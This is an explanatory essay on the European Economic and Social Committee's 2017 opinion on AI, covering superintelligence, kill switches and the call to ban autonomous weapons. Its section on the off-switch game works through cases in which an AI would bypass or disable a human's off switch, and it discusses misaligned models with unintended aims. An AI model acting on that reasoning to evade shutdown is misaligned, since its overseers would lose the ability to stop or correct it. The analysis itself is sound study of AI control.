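# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion on superintelligence, autonomous weapons and long-term AI risk

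## What the opinion is and how it was adopted

On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an assembly of employers, trade unionists and other civil society representatives that advises the institutions of the European Union, adopted its first opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). The opinion concerns AI's effects on the single market, production, consumption, employment and society, and most of its nine pages cover that subject. Towards the end, the committee moved further from its usual business by backing a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and by discussing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The committee produced the opinion without a request from any other EU institution, and it was not binding.

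### The committee and its powers

Under Articles 300 to 304 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the committee advises the European Parliament, the Council (where the ministers of the member states sit) and the European Commission. Member states propose its members, and the Council appoints them for renewable five-year terms. Members are not bound by instructions from anyone. In 2017 the committee had 350 seats, the most the treaty allows. The EESC's *Rules of Procedure of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2019) lists allocations ranging from 24 seats each for Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom to 5 each for Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta.

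Members sit in three groups, one for employers, one for workers, and one for everyone else, such as farmers, consumers and the liberal professions. In practice each group gets a third of the seats, according to the European Parliament's fact sheet *The European Economic and Social Committee* (2024).

The fact sheet lists the fields in which the EU must consult the committee before legislating, including agriculture, transport, employment, public health, consumer protection and the environment. The committee has no veto even in these fields. The institution that asks for an opinion can set a deadline of as little as one month, and if the committee misses it, the institution may go ahead without the opinion.

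The committee can also issue opinions without being asked, known as own-initiative opinions, a right it gained at the Paris summit of October 1972. Members adopt opinions by simple majority, as EU Monitor's *European Economic and Social Committee (EESC)* explains, and the text then goes to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Parliament's fact sheet puts own-initiative opinions at about 15% of some 170 documents a year, while the EESC's *Our work* gives 21% of between 160 and 190. Both work out to a few dozen a year.

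Article 304 lets the committee issue an opinion on its own initiative whenever it thinks this appropriate, with no limit on the subject. The committee could take a position on autonomous weapons only because it needed no request, since neither defence nor arms control is among the fields in which the EU must consult it.

The European Commission and EESC's *Protocol on cooperation* commits the Commission to giving reasons for taking up or not taking up the committee's substantive suggestions, including those in own-initiative opinions. This commitment applies only to the Commission and requires only a reply. The protocol is later than the opinion; in 2017 an earlier one, from February 2012, was in force.

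An opinion can still influence policy without legal force. In a press release a year later, the EESC (2018) wrote that the Commission's new AI strategy mirrored the proposals in the opinion "to a very large extent". The committee was judging its own work, however, and it did not single out the proposals on weapons or superintelligence.

### From the decision to draft to the vote

The work took a little over eight months, from the decision to draft to the plenary vote. The dates stand at the head of the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal and official texts. The committee decided on 22 September 2016 to draft an opinion. (The Official Journal credits that decision to the plenary assembly. The committee's own web record, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives the same date but credits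 the Bureau, the smaller body that runs the committee.)

Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Workers' Group, was the rapporteur, the member who prepares the text and guides it to adoption. The section for the single market, production and consumption, one of the committee's six specialised sections, approved the draft on 4 May 2017. The plenary debated and adopted the opinion on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. It was published on 31 August.

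Nine in ten of those voting were in favour, though the 176 votes came from only about half of the committee's 350 seats. A majority of that size is normal for the committee. Of two later opinions on AI, the EESC's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) passed by 210 votes to 2 with 1 abstention, and the EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) passed by 198 to 1 with 4 abstentions. By comparison, the 14 abstentions in 2017 suggest some real disagreement.

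Weapons and superintelligence were probably not the cause. Perlongo (2017) expected conflicting views above all on whether robots should have legal personality, according to *Livestream*, a notice on the robotics site Robohub on the day of the debate. But the Official Journal gives only the vote totals for the whole text, which do not show how many members cared about a ban on autonomous weapons or would have voted for one by itself.

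Some of the press got the opinion's authorship wrong. *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*, in the London business paper City AM, reported that the Workers' Group had found the eleven areas of concern and called Muller the group's spokesperson. Muller did belong to that group, but spoke as rapporteur for the committee. The vote also rules out a Workers' Group text, because the group held about 117 of the 350 seats, so at least 40 or so of the 159 votes in favour must have come from employers or the third group. The authorship affects how much weight the opinion carries, because a call for human control over machines means something different coming from trade unions alone than from an assembly in which employers hold as many seats. Other outlets ran the committee's press release more or less unchanged. Eurasia Review's *Artificial Intelligence* correctly credited it to the EESC,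 and Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* carried it in a rough translation.

### Did the plenary change the passages on warfare and superintelligence?

As far as a comparison across two languages can show, the passages on weapons and superintelligence did not change between the section's text of 4 May and the published opinion. The section's text survives in Dutch as the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017). Its paragraphs on weapons (1.14, 3.39 and 3.40) and superintelligence (3.41 and 3.42) make the same points, in the same order and under the same numbers, as the Polish text that the Official Journal published in August. So do paragraph 1.3, where the committee complains that superintelligence overshadows the debate about present-day AI, and the closing paragraphs on monitoring. The rejection of legal personality for robots, on which Perlongo expected a fight, also did not change.

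The Dutch text of the opinion attributes to the physicist Stephen Hawking the claims that the arrival of general AI will mean the end of humanity and that AI will from then on develop faster than people can follow. The Polish text attributes only the first claim to him, so the second reads as the committee's own view.

The other difference is in paragraph 3.39. In the Dutch version, the committee argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would not be enough to deal with what AI makes possible in war, so the United Nations talks should also cover cyberwarfare. The matching Polish sentence is not linked to the ban, and read literally it means that dealing properly with AI in war is not enough. This looks like a translation error. The missing credit to Hawking may be another, or an editor may have cut a phrase that seemed redundant. Neither difference looks like an amendment from the floor.

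### What the nine pages cover

The opinion has five parts: conclusions and recommendations, a short account of AI, a long part on opportunities and threats, a part on AI in the service of humanity, and a closing part on monitoring. In paragraph 1.5 the committee names eleven areas in which AI raises challenges for society: ethics; safety; privacy; transparency and explainability; work; education and skills; equality and inclusiveness; law and regulation; governance and democracy; warfare; and superintelligence. The third part covers each area under its own lettered heading and adds a twelfth heading for standards and infrastructure.

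| Heading in the third part | Paragraphs | Number of paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 3.4–3.6 | 3 |
| Safety | 3.7–3.8 | 2 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3.9–3.12 | 4 |
| Privacy | 3.13–3.15 | 3 |
| Standards and infrastructure | 3.16–3.17 | 2 |
| Work | 3.18–3.25 | 8 |
| Education and skills | 3.26–3.27 | 2 |
| Access, equality and inclusiveness | 3.28–3.31 | 4 |
| Law and regulation | 3.32–3.35 | 4 |
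| Governance and democracy | 3.36–3.38 | 3 |
| Warfare | 3.39–3.40 | 2 |
| Superintelligence | 3.41–3.42 | 2 |

Warfare and superintelligence get four of the 39 paragraphs, roughly 250 words in Polish and less than half a printed page. Safety and education get no more paragraphs, but the committee returns to both in its recommendations, calling for safety standards and investment in training. One of the nine recommendation paragraphs (1.6 to 1.14) concerns autonomous weapons. None mentions superintelligence, although the committee repeats the first, on keeping humans in command of machines, as its response in the passage on superintelligence.

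The committee devoted the most space to work. In its view, AI differs from earlier machinery because it replaces mental ability rather than muscle, and so affects highly skilled staff as well as manual workers. The committee thought AI was unlikely to take over every task in a person's job, but expected nearly everyone to have some tasks automated. It worried that a growing pool of flexible workers might be left with badly paid odd tasks, and that software might monitor staff and assign their work. It preferred that people and machines work together, with workers involved in designing the systems.

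The committee distinguished between internal and external safety. Internal safety concerns whether a system is well programmed, resists hacking and keeps running. External safety concerns its use in society, especially in unfamiliar or critical situations and where the system continues to learn after release. The committee wanted AI systems to be used only if they met specific requirements for both. On transparency, it noted that neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, were often black boxes even to their makers. It asked for systems whose decisions people could explain afterwards, for example when an insurer or mortgage lender relies on one. On privacy, it discussed toys, phones and household appliances that send personal data to their manufacturers, who may sell it.

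The opinion's sharpest argument is about liability. The European Parliament had proposed looking into an "e-personality" for robots, which would let a robot bear civil liability for damage it caused. The committee opposed this outright. Liability law makes producers careful because they have to pay when something goes wrong, and they may take less care if the robot is liable instead. The committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, because a human being is always ultimately responsible for a company. Economists call the danger moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. City AM misread it as a worry about the effect on morality.

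The committee's English press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar balance. It is mostly about employment, common European standards and a European infrastructure for AI. It mentions the subjects of paragraphs 3.39 to 3.42 only at the end of a list, with the words "but also warfare and superintelligence".

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

The committee began its account of AI by acknowledging that no precise definition of the term was generally accepted. It then distinguished broadly between narrow AI, which can carry out specific tasks, and general AI, which can carry out any mental task that a human can.

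All AI in use in early 2017 was narrow, meaning that each system was built for a particular job. The committee's examples were virtual assistants, self-driving cars, speech recognition, translation software, automatic news selection, automated financial trading and programs that sift electronic evidence for lawyers. It attributed recent progress to faster computers, large stores of data and machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. General AI did not exist, and the committee did not estimate when it might.

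The opinion never defines superintelligence, although it is one of the eleven areas and has its own heading. The word usually means AI that would far outdo people in nearly all mental work, whereas general AI would match them across the whole range. General AI might not lead to superintelligence at once, or at all, and much of the disagreement about the risk is over how quickly one might follow the other. The committee did not distinguish between the two. Its section on superintelligence includes both Hawking's warning about general AI and a proposal for a kill switch, a means of shutting a system down, for AI that is out of control or superintelligent.

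## What the opinion says about superintelligence and human control

In paragraph 3.41, the committee asks what opportunities and threats superintelligence would bring, but it names no opportunities, and the only threat it mentions is the one in Hawking's warning. In paragraph 3.42, it responds with an approach it calls human-in-command. The opinion mentions general AI once more, at the end, where the committee proposes watching for signs that it is close.

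### Hawking's "could" and the committee's "will"

The committee gives no source for the warning. It closely matches a December 2014 interview in which Hawking said full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. But the opinion states that creating general AI *will* mean the end of humanity. The Dutch text has equally definite wording, so the difference did not come from the Polish translation.

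The change from "could" to "will" matters because if general AI were certain to end humanity, the only sensible advice would be never to build it, whereas a possible disaster is a reason for precautions that grows stronger the more likely the disaster is. The committee did not advise against ever building general AI. It also complained that superintelligence gets too much attention, which it would not have done if it believed the sentence as written. It was evidently passing on a famous man's opinion carelessly, without adopting it.

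Hawking told the BBC that an AI that matched people "would take off on its own", redesigning itself faster and faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The committee's opinion includes the point about speed but omits the self-redesign, so it doesn't explain why an AI that equals people would soon surpass them. Hawking's fuller version is also incomplete, because a machine could outpace people and still do what they want, unless its aims conflict with theirs.

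The BBC presented Hawking's view alongside that of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a good while, and thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help, ignore or destroy us. The committee included no such contrasting view. In 2018, after Hawking's death, EU Reporter quoted Muller recalling his warning. Her version restored the word "could" and the chance of a good outcome.

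### The kill switch and human-in-command

The committee said some experts favour a kill switch or a reset button because of the danger Hawking described. It did not name these experts, but it may have had in mind researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In June 2016 they described a "big red button" that would let a human operator stop an AI in the middle of a harmful sequence of actions, International Business Times reported.

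The committee reported this proposal without endorsing it, and does not seem to have examined it closely. A reset would clear a fault that arose while the system was running, but a system with a badly chosen objective would restart with the same objective. And if the switch is for any system that is out of control or superintelligent, superintelligence alone is grounds for a shutdown, even when the system is behaving well.

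The committee endorsed a human-in-command approach. The official English wording is in the EESC press release, where Muller describes an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". In the slightly weaker Polish text of the opinion, people should always be *able* to keep control. In 3.42 the committee adds that AI should be developed and deployed responsibly and safely.

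The phrase also appears in paragraphs 3.25 and 3.27, which concern jobs. There it means that employees who work alongside AI should keep enough autonomy and control over their work. The same principle therefore has to cover both workplace software and machines more intelligent than humans. An employer can give a clerk more control over new software by changing how the office uses it, but in 2017 there was no comparable way to give humans control over a superintelligence.

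Muller applied the principle to more than technical control. In the press release she said that people should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs, care or medical decisions to hand over. A year later, according to Agence Europe, she wanted humans to take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions as long as a human could explain its reasons.

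This broader meaning addresses superintelligence better than a switch does, because people who decide whether to use AI can also decide not to build a dangerous system. The committee never drew that conclusion, and Muller may have seen little need to. In *People need to stay in control with AI*, an undated interview with the Dutch insurers' association (Verbond van Verzekeraars), she stressed that general AI did not yet exist and said she sided with those who think a machine cannot become conscious, while noting that scholars disagree. But Hawking's argument applies to any machine that is very good at getting results, whether or not it is conscious.

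In response to 3.41, the opinion requires human-in-command but does not say how to achieve it. Elsewhere, the committee came closest to a method by calling for safety standards, rules on which decisions people may hand to AI, and research into safe and robust systems. It did not connect any of these with superintelligence, or explain how people would keep control of a system that could outthink them.

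### Why an off switch may not be enough

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested on the radio that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Six months before the committee's vote, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a machine would let people switch it off. The paper starts from a point made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its authors, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine cannot achieve any goal while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct.

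The game has two players, a human and an AI whose only aim is to do what is best for the human. The AI is considering some action but may not know how much the human would value it. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the AI off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the AI waits, and the human knows which case it is, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average. The AI does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it new information.

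An AI that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 by waiting, so it gains nothing from the human's judgement. If the human mistakenly blocks, say, one good action in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the AI does better to bypass the switch because it believes this benefits the human.

Between these cases, the outcome depends on how sure the AI is and how often the human is wrong. If the AI assigns probability *p* to the good case, and the human makes the wrong call with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*.

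| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate above which waiting stops being the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | about 43% |
| 95% | +8.5 | +9.5 | about 9.5% |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, the AI waits for even a very unreliable human, and switches itself off if the human is any worse. At 95%, it stops waiting and acts alone once the human errs about one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a human who never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the human can err, an AI that is certain has a reason to bypass the switch.

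Sometimes an AI is right to bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an AI that is too uncertain about what people want keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

All this assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, which is least likely with a superintelligence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI helps a person delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code is for. The right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. The wrong code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, but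 fails harmlessly on the new one, for a payoff of −1. If the AI always asks first, the person does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, and the average payoff is 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues found that even a perfectly rational person is sometimes better off with an AI that acts without asking. They also found that in some cases, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. This poses a difficulty for human-in-command, which requires control at all times, because people in such a game cannot keep constant control and also get the best results.

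These simple models each involve one decision, and they show what an AI would have reason to do, not what any real system does. They also assume that the AI already wants what is best for people, which favours the kill switch. The committee's switch was meant for systems that had got out of control, and an AI with its own aims has a much more obvious reason to disable it. A switch is reliable only if the AI cannot interfere with it or does not want to.

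Recent evidence suggests that people are still protected mainly by the limits on what AI can do. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their makers did not intend) to be low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined that judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, this protection will shrink as models improve, and a superintelligence would by definition not have these limits.

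Kill switches still appeal to politicians. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act had just been introduced in the United States.

### Does superintelligence overshadow present-day AI?

The committee complained in both 1.3 and 3.42 that talk of superintelligence overshadows the effects of present-day AI, and in 1.3 it said that superintelligence dominates the debate. But it also wanted to avoid playing everything down, and it called the subject important both times. It gave no evidence for its complaint, such as a count of news stories or parliamentary questions.

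The computer scientist Conitzer (2017) shared this unease that spring. In *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, he asked whether speculation that sounded like science fiction might discredit serious work on the social effects of AI. Conitzer doubted that human-level AI was near, but still wanted the people who worried about it included in the debate, partly because some of the most surprising recent advances had come from researchers with very high hopes for AI. Muller later said, in the European Science-Media Hub's *Raising awareness of the societal impact of AI* (2023), that illustrating every AI story with pictures of RoboCop or the Terminator had harmed public understanding, though she thought the habit had faded.

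The best case for the committee's claim is O'Shaughnessy's (2023) argument, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk but have to choose because their time, money and political capital are limited. One example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to future models more powerful than any then available and so required little of the companies for products already on sale. Another was the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to Congress, where talking about hypothetical systems helped him avoid questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy added that once superintelligence becomes a matter of national security, decisions move to forums that exclude civil society, which is a particular worry for the committee because its members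 represent civil society.

These examples are suggestive, but they do not show that present harms would have got more attention if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Congress might have treated Altman leniently anyway. O'Shaughnessy also assumed that superintelligence was speculative and that progress might slow, and the three years since have weakened that premise. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, took a position closer to the committee's. They said they took long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence got disproportionate attention while highly capable models already needed urgent governance.

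The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, and answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

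That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of the Terminator leaves less for other risks. It does not settle O'Shaughnessy's version, because survey respondents can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage on an official's agenda or a newspaper's choice of stories. They were published eight years after the opinion, so they are weak evidence about the 2017 debate.

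Whether superintelligence gets too much attention is also a question of value that no experiment can answer. It depends on how much attention the risk deserves, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about that. The committee did not say how large it thought the risk was. Attention to superintelligence also does not always come at the expense of present-day AI. The committee wanted safety testing and research into explaining AI decisions for present-day systems, and both would be useful for more powerful ones too.

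### Watching for game-changers

The closing part of the opinion takes general AI more seriously than the complaint about overshadowing might suggest. In 5.1 the committee says that nobody can yet fully judge AI's overall effect on society. It adds that AI is developing so quickly that people need to monitor it critically and respond in time to technological and social "game-changers".

In paragraph 5.2, the technological game-changers are striking or significant leaps in AI's abilities that may mean general AI is approaching. The social ones include heavy job losses with no new jobs in prospect, dangerous situations, system failures and unexpected international events. In 5.3 the committee asks policymakers, industry, unions, employers, consumers, charities, schools, healthcare institutions, academics and others to watch for game-changers together. When one occurs, it wants them to take suitable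 and timely action through policy, law, regulation, self-regulation or negotiation between employers and workers.

The best feature of this plan is that the committee wanted action on signs that general AI was approaching. If Hawking was right that AI would quickly surpass people once it matched them, a warning that came only when general AI arrived would be too late.

The committee did not say how large a leap has to be, what tests would measure it, or who decides that one has happened. Everyone on the list shares the task, so no one in particular is responsible for it, and many of those listed have no power to make rules. The committee offered in 5.4 to lead the debate, but as an advisory body it could not order anyone to act on the outcome.

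The advances of 2026 make a fair test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved between 1992 and 2025. AI made a similar jump in paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that one of its models had reached 41.3%.

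These are striking advances by ordinary standards. Whether they signal general AI is more debatable, since an agent that falls short on most freelance projects cannot yet do every mental task a person can. Forecasts also differ. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls minimal artificial general intelligence before 2028 at over 50%, as Digg reported in November 2026. The researcher Ege Erdil, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

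The committee, however, required only leaps that *may* herald general AI, and 2026 has surely brought such leaps, so by the committee's own standard the time for action has come. If an employers' federation disagreed about the same results, nothing in 5.1 to 5.3 would settle the dispute.

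## The call to ban autonomous weapons

The committee supports the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations for a ban on autonomous weapons, although it left the response to general AI for others to work out. It states this support in paragraph 1.14, the last of its recommendations, where it also welcomes the coming United Nations talks. In 3.39 it repeats its support and adds that such a ban deserves serious analysis and consideration. Paragraph 3.40 is a single sentence about terrorism. The committee never says why it wants a ban, so the reasons have to be taken from the campaign it endorsed.

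### Support for a ban, or for considering one?

The extra remark in 3.39 makes the committee's position ambiguous, because someone who already supports a ban has no obvious reason to recommend considering one. The committee may have sympathised with the campaigners and wanted governments to discuss a ban, without saying that they should agree to one. Or it may have already decided to support a ban and meant the remark for the governments about to meet at the UN, which were still undecided.

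The firmer reading fits the text better. Both paragraphs state the committee's support for the campaigners' call, which was for a ban rather than a study of one. Paragraph 1.14, which anyone looking for the committee's demands would read first, has no qualification. The European Parliament also understood the opinion this way, listing it in the preamble to its 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons as calling for a ban.

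The committee put little work into the question, which favours the weaker reading. It did not define autonomous weapons or mention any objection to a ban, whereas it gave reasons for rejecting legal personality for robots and answered a counterargument.

The ban's scope is also unclear. The Polish text refers to a ban on *using* autonomous weapons, whereas Human Rights Watch (2017) also wanted to outlaw their development and production. Under a ban on use alone, a state could still design, build and stockpile the weapons, ready for use if a war went badly. The committee endorsed the campaigners' call without reservation, so the narrower wording is probably loose drafting or translation. Some governments do hold the narrower position, however. Human Rights Watch (2018) noted that when China called for a ban in April 2018, it confirmed that it meant only a ban on use.

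### Cyberwarfare and terrorism

The talks that the committee welcomed take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In December 2016 the treaty's members set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, to meet in 2017. The committee wanted this group to discuss AI in cyberwarfare too. A program that breaks into a power grid on its own and shuts it down could kill hospital patients without firing anything, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

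That was a fair point, but the CCW was an awkward place to pursue it. The treaty covers conventional weapons, and governments were already discussing cyber operations in a separate group of UN experts. That group ended in June 2017, weeks after the committee's vote, without agreeing on a report, partly because members disagreed about how the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Moving the subject to the CCW would have added this dispute to talks that already had difficult disputes of their own.

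The committee adds in 3.40 that AI must not fall into the hands of people or regimes that want to use it for terrorism. It proposes no means of preventing this, and its other recommendations would make AI easier to obtain. In 3.28 it wants AI systems to be accessible to everyone and developed in the open, and in 1.9 it asks for a European infrastructure with open-source learning environments. Anyone, including terrorists, can copy open-source software. The committee could have distinguished between ordinary AI tools and the few that are dangerous enough to restrict. It comes close in 3.32, where it supports a review of EU laws in six areas, including "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU already controls exports of such goods, but the committee does not connect those controls with terrorism.

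### The campaign behind the call

Human Rights Watch, a New York-based organisation that investigates abuses worldwide, began arguing for a ban in November 2012 in a report it wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It wanted the ban to take effect before any army fielded the weapons. The CCW's members had set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle.

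Human Rights Watch then co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in London in April 2013 with a mock robot on display (PTV News, *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*). The campaign later grew to 76 organisations in 32 countries. Human Rights Watch (2014) told a CCW meeting that greater autonomy could have military and even humanitarian advantages, but that full autonomy was "a step too far".

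In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI researchers that gave the campaign technical authority. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, so once a major power started mass-producing them, they would become cheap and reach the black market, and from there terrorists and dictators. The signatories asked for a ban on *offensive* autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which would leave room for defensive systems. The committee made no such exception. Its sentence on terrorism expresses a worry similar to the signatories', although nothing in the opinion shows that the committee took it from the letter.

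A second letter came in August 2017, too late to influence the opinion. In it, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, warned of a third revolution in warfare and asked the CCW's members to find a way to protect people from it. Many news reports described this as a call for a ban, but the word does not appear in the letter. In a speech published by European Business Review, a representative of the French defence company Thales treated talk of the end of the human race as a way to grab headlines, but accepted that debate about moral and political limits on intelligent weapons was legitimate.

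### The arguments for a ban and the reply from existing law

Much of the campaign's case rests on the laws of war. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither judgement follows a formula. A man with a rifle may be a guard, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender, and people tell which partly by understanding his intentions. Human Rights Watch argued in 2017 that fully autonomous weapons could never replicate all the human characteristics these judgements require.

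Several governments, notably those of the United States and Russia, replied that existing law is sufficient. The rules on distinction and excessive harm apply to every weapon, so using one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal. Many states must also review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. On this view, a ban is unnecessary for weapons that cannot comply with the law and does harm by also prohibiting those that can. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire because it has no life to lose. The United States made this humanitarian argument to the expert group in 2018.

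The campaign's argument was always weakest in its use of the word "never", and advances in AI since 2017 have weakened it further. The governments' argument also has a gap, because the existing rules restrict what an attack may do but do not specify how much a commander must know about a target before a machine strikes it. Systems that learn are also harder to test, since they may behave differently on the battlefield than they did in review.

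The campaigners' other legal argument is that no one may be accountable when an autonomous weapon kills a family by mistake. The commander may not have been able to foresee it, the programmer intended no crime, and a court cannot punish a machine. Defenders of existing law answer that the commander who chose to send the weapon remains responsible. That answer covers cases where the commander was reckless, but not cases where everyone behaved reasonably and the weapon still did something no one expected.

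The committee feared that producers would become careless if robots were liable. It did not use this argument to support a ban on autonomous weapons, though it is a good one, since armies might also become careless if nobody is responsible for what a weapon does. However, the argument supports strict rules on responsibility at least as well as it supports a ban. For example, a state could accept liability for everything its weapons do, whether or not anyone was at fault.

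The objection based on human dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch said in 2014 that letting machines make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield would cross a fundamental moral line. Someone killed by such a machine would die without any person having considered whether they should. Critics can fairly ask whether firing an artillery shell at a map reference shows the victims more respect. People who find the dignity objection decisive will want a ban however well the weapons perform.

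The last worry is escalation. Machines that respond to each other in fractions of a second could turn a border incident into a battle before any officer understood what was happening, and leaders may start wars more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. At the first expert meeting, in November 2017, the delegation of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2017), a group of academics, said that an arms race towards ever more autonomy was already emerging, and that the technology for weapons that choose their own targets already existed and could be deployed soon. It cited the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov, which had said it was developing a combat module that used neural networks to identify targets, though ICRAC could not verify the company's claims. The Asilomar principles of January 2017 also warn against such a race.

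Existing law helps least with escalation, because the laws of war regulate how armies fight but do little to stop them from arming. This is the best reason for a new treaty. But a treaty would be difficult to enforce, because the same drone can run software that waits for a human to approve each strike or software that does not. Inspectors could not tell the difference by looking at the aircraft, and a government could switch from one to the other overnight.

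### What counts as autonomous?

Governments cannot ban autonomous weapons without defining them, and their definitions differ greatly. Suppose a soldier draws a box on a map and sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds there in the next hour. The soldier can recall the drone but does not see or approve the individual targets.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Does the drone count? |
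|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, 2012 | Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2017 | It understands higher-level intent and decides on its own course of action | No |
| China, 2018 | Among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2017 | Once activated, it selects and fires on targets without meaningful human control | Depends on whether setting the area and the hour is meaningful control |

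The campaign's wording comes from *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* (Wareham, 2017). In it, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries investing in weapons with less and less human control.

A government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly can support a ban without giving up much, because hardly any weapon it plans to build would qualify. China's support in 2018 looks less impressive for this reason. A broad definition would cover the guns that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, which fire automatically because no sailor could react in time, and navies will not give them up.

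In 2017, ICRAC suggested avoiding the difficulty by asking what control humans must keep over a weapon, rather than arguing about AI and levels of autonomy. The committee's human-in-command principle is similar, but the committee did not mention it in its paragraphs on war. Under ICRAC's approach, states would still have to agree on how much control is enough. But the approach focuses on what the campaigners objected to, and it would still make sense after the technology had changed.

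### What followed in Geneva and Brussels

The experts were due to begin talks in August 2017, but the UN cancelled that session because some states had not paid their contributions. The first meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 17 November (Wareham, 2018, *Report on Activities*). It ended with an agreement to continue the talks in 2018. France and Germany had proposed a political declaration that would not be legally binding.

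The committee called for a ban before any EU government did. By the campaign's count, 22 states supported a ban before April 2018, none of them in the EU. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined them that month, making Austria the first EU member state to do so. Human Rights Watch thought at the time that states could conclude a treaty by the end of 2019.

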